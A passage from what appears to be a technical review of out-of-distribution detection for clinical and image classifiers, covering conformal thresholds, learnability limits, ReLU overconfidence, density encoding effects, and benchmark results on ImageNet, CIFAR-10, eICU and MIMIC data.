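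A team that wants a guarantee for its own calibration set can use a stricter version from the same paper. The guarantee holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, and for every threshold at once, but the gate is less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration cases, the ordinary gate at the 1% level flags a new case if no more than nine calibration cases score at least as high. By the paper's formula, the stricter gate flags it only if no more than three do.

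Neither version controls the false alarm rate within a subgroup. If 5% of a hospital's patients are over 90 and all the false alarms occur among them, an overall rate of 1% means that the gate wrongly stops one in five of them.

A low false alarm rate doesn't mean that most flags are correct. Suppose 20 of 10,000 patients are OOD and the gate flags all of them. A 1% false alarm rate adds about 100 ordinary patients, so about one flag in six is correct. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can keep the expected share of false alarms among the flags at or below a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. The procedure needs the whole batch, so it would suit a nightly review better than a gate that must act on each patient immediately.

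Combining the p-values into a single test of the batch is riskier. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but these all depend on the same calibration set. When there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a Fisher test set to a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of about 20.5%.

A hospital's patients also change over the years, and the calibration set goes out of date. Resetting the threshold on recent patients seems an easy fix, but some of them may be OOD and nobody has labelled them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on any such method. Suppose that a share π of recent cases is OOD, and that their scores look just like the top α of ordinary scores. The recent scores then look exactly like those of a purely ordinary population in which high scores have become more common.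 A method that guarantees the false alarm rate has to allow for that possibility and raise the threshold. In this worst case it catches at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the OOD cases, whereas the right threshold would catch all of them. With α = 1% and π = 5%, that is 17%. The limit applies only to methods without labels, so it may be worth having someone check a sample of recent cases by hand.

### Learning from ordinary cases alone

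No gate can catch every kind of OOD case. Every useful gate passes some region of possible inputs, and an OOD group that lies entirely inside that region never triggers it. For example, if a software fault replaced every patient's record with the training average, the inputs would have a completely different distribution, but each record would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so a gate based on that distance would pass them all. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) cites a similar general result, that no test can tell a given distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance.

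A more useful question is what a detector can learn when the OOD cases are restricted. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on ID cases and is then tested on a mixture of ID and OOD cases. Detection is learnable for a family of ID and OOD distributions if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could reach as the training set grows. The rate of improvement must hold for every pair of distributions in the family. Detection can therefore be learnable even if the best available rule makes errors.

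With no restriction on the family of distributions, OOD detection is not learnable, because ID and OOD cases can overlap. Suppose ordinary patients have lab values between 0 and 10, and OOD patients have values between 5 and 15. For a patient with a value of 7, the best rule is to pass them if OOD patients are rare and flag them if OOD patients are common. The training data contain no OOD patients, so they can't be used to determine which rule is better. Fang and colleagues obtain the same result when they measure performance by AUROC instead of error.

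OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when ID and OOD cases never overlap. Researchers often measure the size of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning will work with enough data. Fang and colleagues prove that it doesn't guarantee this for OOD detection, even without overlap. For standard ReLU networks and for detectors based on softmax or energy, they show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A table of categories meets this condition, but 30 yes-or-no columns already allow more than a billion records, so the result is little help in practice.

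Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger negative result and several positive ones. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that OOD detection would be learnable if the class of rules had a finite VC dimension and contained a perfect rule. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a class of VC dimension 1, in which each rule accepts all but a single number from 0 to 1. Any finite set of ordinary cases leaves out infinitely many numbers, so a detector can't learn from it which one to flag.

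If a share *a* of incoming cases is OOD, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below *a*(1 − *a*) for every pair of non-overlapping distributions. With 10% OOD cases, this bound is 9%. Flagging nothing gives an error of 10%, so in the worst case the training data barely help.

The positive results require the designer to know more about the data. Each row in the table below assumes that ID and OOD cases don't overlap. The last column shows whether one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair of distributions in the family. Where it isn't, a method can still succeed, but the amount of data it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

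| What else the designer knows | Rule that works | Sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | No |
| OOD cases lie more than a known distance τ from the ID region | Accept anything within τ of a training case | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| The ID or the OOD density is smooth, to a known degree | Accept anything very close to a training case, or anything in a dense enough region | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
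| The ID region is convex and its distribution has a density | Accept anything inside the convex hull of the training cases | No, with two or more features |

The rule for a known distance is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. It never accepts an OOD case, because all of them lie further than τ from every training case. It flags ID cases at first, but fewer as the training data fill the ID region. A maximum size matters because a finite number of balls with radius τ can cover a bounded region. That number can still be enormous. With ten features, a grid with only four intervals per feature has about a million cells.

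A convex hull rule flags any case outside the smallest convex region that contains all the training cases. It would flag the patient with a blood pressure of 110/88 from the earlier example, whom a range rule would pass. But the rule fails if most ordinary cases lie exactly on the edge of the region. For instance, if nearly all of them lie on a circle, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon inside the circle, so the rule flags almost every new ordinary case. The table therefore includes the condition that the cases have a density, which rules out such a concentration.

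None of these rules covers OOD cases that overlap with ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and leave the theory of near-OOD detection open. Garov and Chaudhuri's result for smooth densities fills part of the gap, but only where there is no overlap, so it doesn't help with the intensive care patients split at age 70, whose measurements overlap heavily. Both papers study worst cases, so a particular detector may still do well on a particular shift. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

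### Confidence far from the training data

Scores based on a classifier's output have a more specific problem. Many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network built this way divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, its logits are a linear function of the input,

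f(x) = Vx + a

where the matrix V and the vector a stay the same throughout the region.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to work out what happens when every feature of a case x is multiplied by a growing factor β. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the case must eventually enter one region and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is β(V_k · x) + a_k, where V_k is row k of V, which is linear in β. Lines with different slopes move ever further apart, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. The proof holds for almost every starting case x and requires that no two rows of V are identical within a region, which seems very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network.

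Suppose that in the outermost region of a mortality model's input space, the logit for death exceeds the logit for survival by half the distance from the average patient, in standard deviations. At a distance of 4, the gap is 2 and the predicted risk of death is 88%. At 10 the risk is 99.3%, and at 20 it is 99.995%. The softmax baseline would therefore give the most extreme patient the lowest OOD score. Chow's rule wouldn't reject the case either, and dividing the logits by a temperature only makes the model reach the same confidence at a greater distance. The energy score also fails if the largest logit keeps rising, though it would flag the case if all the logits were falling.

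This behaviour comes from the type of network, and other classifiers can avoid it. Hein and colleagues contrast it with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms like e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training case x_l. Far from all the training cases, every term approaches zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities. By their formula, with two classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, any case at least 2.5 units from the nearest training case gets a probability between 49% and 51% for each class.

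The theorem about ReLU networks applies only in the limit as inputs grow without bound. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. A column of lab values often has no such limit. For example, if someone enters a creatinine of 1 mg/dL in µmol/L, the model receives 88 instead of 1. A range rule would stop this record, so a designer can handle the most extreme inputs without relying on the model's confidence. The theorem doesn't show how confident the network will be about an unusual combination of values that are each in range.

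Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that the usual measures of uncertainty across several networks also stop changing with distance from the training data. They let a single feature grow while the others stay fixed, which is closer to a data-entry error than scaling the whole record. Their theorem covers the highest class probability, the variance of the predictions across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information. Mutual information is high when individual networks are confident but disagree, and is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. As the feature grows, each network's prediction approaches a fixed value, so every measure calculated from those predictions does too.

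The fixed value can be above or below the gate's threshold, depending on how the networks happen to disagree. If five networks each become certain far from the data and all predict death, the mutual information is zero and the gate detects no uncertainty. If three predict death and two predict survival, the mutual information is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes, and the gate could flag the case. Ulmer and Cinà prove that moving further from the training data eventually stops raising the score. They acknowledge that diverse networks might detect OOD cases, but point to experiments in which such methods often failed.

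Their proof assumes that in the outermost region, the feature affects every logit of every network. This assumption can fail, for instance where a boundary between two classes runs parallel to the feature's axis. The proof also doesn't cover categorical features, because a category can't grow towards infinity. Decision trees have a similar limit because a tree's prediction is constant beyond its last cut on a feature. Neither theorem covers tabular foundation models, so only experiments can show how confident they are on inputs far from the table they receive as context.

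### Density depends on the encoding

A density score avoids these problems because it doesn't use the classifier, but generative models have still failed to recognise entire sets of unfamiliar images as outliers. Many researchers blamed inaccurate density estimates, but Le Lan and Dinh show that even a perfect estimate wouldn't solve the problem, because the density of a case depends on how its features are encoded.

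If an invertible function f converts a feature x into z = f(x), the density changes according to

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Where f spreads values apart, the density falls, and where f pushes them together, it rises. (With several features, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′.)

Suppose the natural logarithm of a lab value follows a standard normal distribution. The values 0.1 and 10 have logarithms of −2.3 and 2.3, so both have a density of 0.028 on the log scale. The density on the raw scale is the log-scale density divided by the value, which gives 0.28 at 0.1 and 0.0028 at 10. Changing the scale therefore creates a 100-fold difference in density, although the patients and the information about them are the same.

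The choice of scale changes which values a gate flags. Suppose two gates each flag the 5% of ordinary patients with the lowest density, one using the log scale and the other the raw scale. The log-scale gate flags values below 0.14 and above 7.1, so it stops both 0.1 and 10. The raw-scale gate flags values below 0.026 and above 5.2, so it passes 0.1 but stops 6, which the log-scale gate passes. Both have a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, so calibration can't show which one is better.

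A designer could also replace each value with its percentile among ordinary patients. The density is then the same everywhere, and no patient is more unusual than any other. Le Lan and Dinh prove that encodings can do even more than this. Suppose someone wants the density to equal a function s(x) of their own choosing, which may rank the cases in any order. The encoding

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

has the derivative p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). With several features, it is enough to re-encode one column in this way. The proof assumes continuous features with a density that is positive throughout a convex region, and an s that is continuous and never gets arbitrarily close to zero.

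Knowing the overall distribution of encoded data is not enough to tell which cases are unusual. Le Lan and Dinh prove that with two or more features, an encoding can swap the densities of any two cases without changing the overall distribution. So even when a normalizing flow encodes the data as a Gaussian, being near the centre doesn't show that a case is safe.

Ordinary conventions for encoding data can mislead a detector, although few people would design an encoding to do so, as Le Lan and Dinh accept. For example, one monitor may record heart rate and another its reciprocal, the time between beats. The proof doesn't carry over directly to categorical columns, but similar choices arise there. Splitting "emergency admission" into ten detailed codes makes each code rarer, so the detector is more likely to flag the patients who have them. Changing raw values to logarithms doesn't affect a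 range rule, because the values stay in the same order.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, a sound method should give the same answer under any invertible encoding of the data, as an ideal classifier would. A designer could reply that the choice of scale reflects useful knowledge. For example, the log scale is right if a tenfold fall in a lab value is as worrying as a tenfold rise. This reply is compatible with their conclusion that such assumptions should be explicit.

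### When the designer knows which departures matter

The negative results apply to detectors designed without knowledge of what the OOD cases will look like. The designer of a hospital gate usually knows something about these cases. The Rotterdam team, for example, could have written a rule to flag heart surgery patients without learning it from data.

One way to use such knowledge is to compare the density p(x) of ordinary cases with a background density b(x) for the OOD cases the designer expects. The ratio p(x)/b(x) doesn't depend on the encoding, because changing the encoding divides both densities by the same factor. If the designer of the lab-value gate expects faulty values to spread evenly on the log scale from 0.01 to 100, the ratio is 0.26 for both 0.1 and 10, whether the calculation uses raw values or logarithms. A plain density score is also a ratio, with a background that is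 uniform on whatever scale the data use. The ratio still depends on a guess about the OOD cases, and that guess may be wrong.

If examples of a known hazard are available, the designer can use the conformal method to limit misses instead of false alarms. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, do this for a robot that must refuse unsafe actions. They set the threshold using examples of unsafe actions held out from training. To keep the probability of missing a new hazard at or below δ, they need at least 1/δ − 1 examples, which is 19 for δ = 5%.

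Suppose the Rotterdam team borrows the records of 99 heart surgery patients from Amsterdam, scores them with its detector, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new heart surgery patient is exchangeable with those 99, the probability of scoring below the threshold is at most 5/100. Like the bound on false alarms, this bound is an average over calibration sets. It applies only to this kind of patient, not to children or unit errors.

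A worse detector now flags more ordinary patients. One with random scores would still miss only 5% of the heart surgery patients, but it would flag about 95% of everyone else. Even a good detector can't separate patients whose records look the same. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar cases into cells and counting the safe cases that share a cell with a hazard. If 30 of 100 ordinary patients share a cell with a heart surgery patient, a rule that makes one decision per cell must also flag those 30 to catch every heart surgery patient. Adding a column for the type of surgery would separate the two groups, but a better score on the existing columns could separate only patients whose records differ within a cell.

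## Controlled tests on image classifiers

The theory describes worst cases, so only experiments can show how well a detector does on a particular shift. Most of these experiments use images, partly because large collections of labelled photographs and classifiers trained on them are public. A second collection with different categories can supply the unknown classes, and a person can check those images by eye, whereas no one can tell at a glance whether a row of lab values comes from a new kind of patient.

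### How researchers build a benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods on four image benchmarks. The simplest benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. A network learns to classify them from 50,000 training images, and another 9,000 serve as the ID test set. The near-OOD images come from two other collections of object photographs. The far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

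Some of these collections contain objects from the classifier's known categories, so the researchers removed 1,203 images from one near-OOD set and 1,305 from one far-OOD set. They also set aside OOD images for tuning the detectors, from categories that don't appear in the test. Many earlier studies had tuned on the test images, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use.

The largest benchmark uses ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images. With so many categories, it is hard to say which other objects resemble them, so Zhang and colleagues called an OOD set "near" if detectors did badly on it. The gap in detector performance between near and far sets on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of this definition. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of the methods.

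| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH, which removes some of the network's internal activations and rescales the rest, is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Among all the methods, Zhang and colleagues found none that was consistently best.

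These tests measure how well detectors flag unknown classes. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so in a second version Zhang and colleagues counted blurred and restyled images of known objects as ID, and every method did much worse. Other researchers want detectors to flag such covariate shifts, but detectors do poorly on that task too. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), most had an AUROC of only 55–60% on computer-generated images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that when tests include covariate shifts, elaborate detectors do about as well as the softmax baseline or worse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also points out that a single score can't show which kind of shift raised it. A gate meant to stop unknown classes may therefore also stop blurred images that the classifier handles well.

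Mistakes in building a benchmark can affect results more than the choice of detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites an earlier finding that in some popular OOD sets for ImageNet, more than half the images showed objects from the training categories. Balachandran's audit initially found that a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, and both the classifier and the detector had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained, the AUROC was 91.1%. A hospital team would make the same mistake if it tested a gate on heart surgery patients but left some of them in the detector's training data.

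### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that cleaner benchmarks and better formulas don't address the main problem. Most detectors for classifiers use either the network's internal features or its logits. A feature-based score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, while a logit-based score, such as the softmax baseline, measures how uncertain the model is about which known label fits. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, which is what a gate must detect. Detectors can do well on benchmarks because inputs from a different distribution often have distant features and uncertain labels, but training doesn't ensure that they will.

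Detection based on a classifier's features can fail because training only teaches the classifier to separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, although the difference between a cat and a dog is clear in the pixels.

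Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to measure how much of a detector's error comes from such missing information. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images to separate the two. Real detectors don't have access to the OOD images beforehand, so the oracle's performance serves as a ceiling for every feature-based method. They tested the oracle on four ImageNet classifiers, and it still made errors on the harder OOD sets. They call these errors irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier than a linear one might separate some of the remaining images.

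A second source of error is that the detector fails to separate the useful information in the features from the rest. A feature vector has hundreds of directions, and only a few of them distinguish a given kind of OOD image. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two transformer networks.

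A designer can't pick the right directions once and reuse them for every shift. For one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of unknown classes, made detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs much worse. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 correctly built tests on images, documents and text. A linear classifier that had seen the OOD cases had an AUROC of 87–100%, and no ordinary detector matched it. The size of the gap varied a lot, though. On the memos, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 93.7%, against 98.5% for the linear classifier.

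Overlapping features are also a problem for logit-based scores, because the network computes its logits from those features. These scores also fail when the network has low confidence on ID images or high confidence on OOD images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is rightly low. When Li and colleagues used just these images as the ID set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. On pictures of striped textures, ImageNet classifiers were as confident as on ordinary photographs, and all the logit-based scores did about as well as chance.

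Li and colleagues also measured FPR95 for 14 networks on three OOD sets. This is the share of OOD images that a gate lets through when it wrongly rejects 5% of ID images. The softmax baseline let through 66.5% on average, and the other logit-based scores let through more than 60%.

### Ensembles, outliers, scale and generative models

Ensemble methods train several networks and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited training data the networks would all agree, yet OOD inputs would still exist, so disagreement can't be the right measure of whether an input is OOD. They tested this with a Bayesian model, which keeps a distribution over its parameters instead of one value for each. The model classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of an existing network. As its training set grew, its uncertainty shrank, and its OOD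 detection got worse until it was close to that of an ordinary single model.

More data will not always settle every parameter, though the argument assumes it will. If the heart surgery column is zero for every patient in the Rotterdam training data, no number of patients can determine its weight in a logistic regression. A Bayesian version would stay uncertain about that weight, so its prediction for the first heart surgery patient would be less confident. The experiment also doesn't test the full objection, because it covered only a final layer and no ensemble of separately trained networks.

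Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known labels for those images. Li and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with images from 597 other categories. Detection improved on most sets of unknown classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the added images. However, accuracy on altered images of the ten known objects fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to assign low confidence to anything slightly unusual, including images it could otherwise have classified.

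Larger networks trained on more data help because they learn more features, but progress on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even for the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best real detector did worse than the oracle. A few networks improved suddenly on ImageNet-OOD after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection its images come from, so some of the apparent gains from pretraining may come from familiarity with those images.

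Generative models estimate the density of the inputs. Besides the problem of encoding, Li and colleagues use a small example to show another reason why an accurate estimate can make a poor detector. Suppose ID values are normally distributed around 0 and OOD values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct ID density, −3 and +3 are equally unusual, although nearly all OOD values are positive, and the AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong density centred far below zero would rate higher values as more unusual, giving an AUROC of 92.1%. Choosing that density deliberately would require knowing where the OOD values lie.

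Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with real features. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with one that ignores correlations and differences in spread. As the model's fit to the ID images worsened, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model, which scores an image by how well it can remove added noise. It did reasonably well on plant and animal photographs but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

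### How training changes the result

Li and colleagues argue that classification doesn't require a network to learn the features a detector needs. If so, detection should depend on how the classifier was trained as well as on the detector. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* using 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They ran 21 detectors on each network, against eight OOD sets ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

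Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection only up to the accuracy of the standard network, 76.19%, although many researchers had assumed that greater accuracy always helps. Below that level, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38, mostly because networks hardened against deliberate attacks were both less accurate and worse at detection. Above it, the correlation was −0.082, which is described as a decline but is so weak that accuracy is practically no guide to detection. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across 54 networks of many architectures, where AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 75% and then varied widely.

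Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible causes. The type of OOD set explained 34%, and the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Some of the detectors that score highest on benchmarks rely on activation patterns typical of the standard network, and newer training methods change those patterns by blending images or softening the labels. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, likewise trace the erratic results of the Mahalanobis distance to differences in feature-vector length between networks.

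Detectors also differ in how they treat ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. The softmax baseline separated correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but only 67.7% when the ID images were misclassified ones. For nearest neighbours the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training data, had 89.7% for both. A gate based on softmax confidence therefore raises many of its false alarms on difficult but familiar cases. (That might be welcome if the aim were to catch the model's errors.)

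Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading benchmark methods generally reliable for networks with standard training. For other networks, they recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or running a test on the specific network. Their main study covers only one architecture, though a smaller check on transformers gave consistent results.

How well a classifier detects out-of-distribution images also depends on the task it was trained for. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared networks trained for four tasks on the same fetal ultrasound images. Networks trained to recognise the scanner were the best at detecting both changes in image quality and images of the wrong body part. Those trained for the clinical task, identifying the view of the fetus, were almost never the best.

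In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photographs without ink marks, then tested 40 detection methods on this and other tasks. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black ink looks less like a reddish lesion and so should be easier to detect. Detection also changed when the researchers digitally recoloured the same objects, so differences between the photographs can't explain the effect.

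They attribute this to colour already varying a lot in the network's features. The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the usual variation in that direction, so it gives little weight to an unusual colour. This would also explain why Li and colleagues got better detection from a cruder covariance matrix. Using the covariance helps when a case breaks a familiar correlation, as the new patient did in the blood pressure example, but it makes detection harder when a case departs in a direction where ordinary cases vary widely.

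### Detecting known kinds of departure

The main reply is that a designer often knows what kind of departure to expect. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend the density ratio as a principled method, not merely a patch for density models that fail. Their ratio uses a stand-in for the OOD cases as its background. Li and colleagues agree that this kind of ratio is the right quantity, but object that the designer rarely knows the distribution of the OOD cases. The dispute is therefore over how good the stand-in can be.

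In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class of "anything else", represented by cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work if its examples are representative of the inputs that will arrive later, but they doubt that this is realistic for self-driving cars, which meet something different each time. It is more realistic for a hospital that knows which patients its model has never seen.

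Researchers also disagree about whether to flag covariate shifts at all. Li and colleagues would often rather have a model cope with a noisy image or a different hospital's scanner than flag it. Anthony and colleagues defend flagging ink marks, because the marks make the classifier less accurate and the patient's record doesn't mention them. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether the model still works on the shifted cases. *TASTE* (2026) tries to account for this with a detector that targets shifts affecting the prediction. Rotating an image, for example, can badly reduce accuracy while hardly changing the image's overall statistics.

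### What carries over to tables

The argument about logits applies to any classifier. For a model with two outcomes, the softmax baseline gives the highest OOD score to patients with a predicted risk near 50%, even if the hospital has treated thousands of similar patients. It also passes an unfamiliar patient whenever the model is confident.

The argument about overlapping features applies less strongly to tabular models, because their gate can use the original columns. An image detector usually depends on the classifier's features, since a single pixel means little on its own. A column such as age or type of surgery is meaningful by itself, so a detector can use it even if the classifier ignores it. The warning from the dog experiment therefore applies more to a tumour classifier that scores cases by its own internal features than to a mortality model with a separate gate.

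The chosen directions didn't transfer, which is one more reason to be cautious about methods that select columns, such as OutPro. The detector rankings carry over least. ASH and similar methods alter a neural network's activations, so they can't run on a random forest.

Some of the same difficulties appear outside images. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on regression networks that predict the properties of materials. It included supervised probes, similar to the oracle, as an upper bound. One of them had an average AUROC of only 54.2%, although probes were almost perfect in several settings. In 111 settings, the network's average error was no higher on OOD materials than on ID ones, so a gate that refused all the OOD materials would have withheld predictions that were, on average, at least as accurate as the ID predictions.

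## Controlled tests on tabular data

Before testing a detector, researchers have to decide which cases count as OOD, and this is harder for tabular data than for photographs. A mortality model has only two outcomes, so they can't simply add an unknown class. Instead, they have created OOD cases by corrupting records, withholding groups of patients from training, or taking patients from another database. The same detector can look nearly perfect in one of these tests and useless in another.

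### The first tests on hospital records

Ulmer and colleagues ran some of the first such tests in 2020. Their models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. The data covered 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III database) and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States (the eICU database). For each of fourteen measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, the researchers calculated six statistics over seven stretches of time, which gave 588 features. They compared scores based on the confidence of neural networks, or on disagreement within ensembles, with scores from an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, which use only the inputs.

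In one test, the researchers imitated data errors by multiplying a random feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and repeated this for 100 features. For most of the networks, the detection AUROC fell far below 50%, even though larger errors should be easier to detect. These networks were more confident about corrupted records than about real ones, as the theory of ReLU networks predicts. The two input-based detectors and one Bayesian network didn't have this problem. However, the Bayesian network predicted mortality badly, with an AUROC of about 62% against 82–85% for the other models, and the researchers suspect that underfitting explains its apparent success.

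In another test, they withheld patients from training by ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis, and treated the withheld group as OOD. Every detector failed on every group except newborns, although many features differed significantly between a group and everyone else. A significant difference in averages doesn't mean that individual patients are easy to tell apart. Suppose one group has an average heart rate of 88 and the rest 84, with a standard deviation of 15 in both. With thousands of patients, the difference would be statistically significant, but a detector based on heart rate would have an AUROC of only 57%.

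### Excluded patients as test cases

A hospital choosing a detector needs tests that match its own patients. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) suggests starting with patients already excluded from the training data. These exclusions may depend on fixed characteristics, such as age, or on things that change during the stay, such as treatment or the number of days until discharge. A team can also imitate a new disease by withholding all patients with a particular diagnosis from training.

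The researchers tried this on Amsterdam intensive care records, with the same prediction task as in the Dutch example. Doctors would use such a model only when considering a discharge, so its training data consist of each patient's last day in the unit. Records from earlier days can serve as OOD cases. Nearly all the detectors did better the further patients were from discharge, and a normalizing flow was almost perfect for patients four to five days away. The flow also detected patients receiving drugs to support their heart or blood pressure, with an AUROC of 97–98%.

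For COVID-19 patients, the flow had an AUROC above 90%, while the autoencoders and probabilistic principal component analysis were above 70%. The test included only 130 confirmed patients. Their records came from a separate national collection, so differences in how staff recorded the data may have made them easier to detect.

Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend checking why a detector flags a case. A team can split the patients on one feature, such as heart rate, and use SHAP to see whether that feature contributes most to the OOD scores. Doctors can review the ordinary patients with the highest scores in the same way. Speed matters if the explanation has to appear alongside the flag. The autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis were almost 30 times faster than the other methods.

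One of their warnings applies to most medical risk models. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned, so a detector may rate these patients as unusual simply because there are few of them. A gate would then withhold predictions for the patients the model is meant to find. A team should calculate the false alarm rate separately for patients with and without the outcome.

### The intensive care benchmark

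Azizmalayeri and colleagues extended these tests in a benchmark first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They used data from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database. They tested seven detectors that model the inputs directly and 17 that use the outputs or internal features of a trained mortality classifier. They ran each of the 17 on three kinds of network: a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a transformer designed for tables.

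The table below gives AUROC in percent for some of the combinations. In the columns headed "other database", the detector has to recognise patients from the database it was not trained on. The remaining columns split a single database. White patients are ID in the ethnicity split, patients over 70 are ID in both age splits, and patients first admitted to the cardiac unit are ID in the care unit split.

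| Detector | eICU, other database | eICU, ethnicity | eICU, age | MIMIC-IV, other database | MIMIC-IV, care unit | MIMIC-IV, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 99.8 | 79.4 | 56.8 |
| Normalizing flow | 100.0 | 61.1 | 49.7 | 87.4 | 31.8 | 51.6 |
| Local outlier factor | 96.5 | 56.0 | 49.5 | 99.2 | 73.5 | 55.3 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 96.9 | 58.4 | 51.6 | 99.7 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
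| Softmax baseline, plain network | 51.2 | 47.1 | 46.3 | 13.4 | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| Softmax baseline, transformer | 74.3 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 53.4 |

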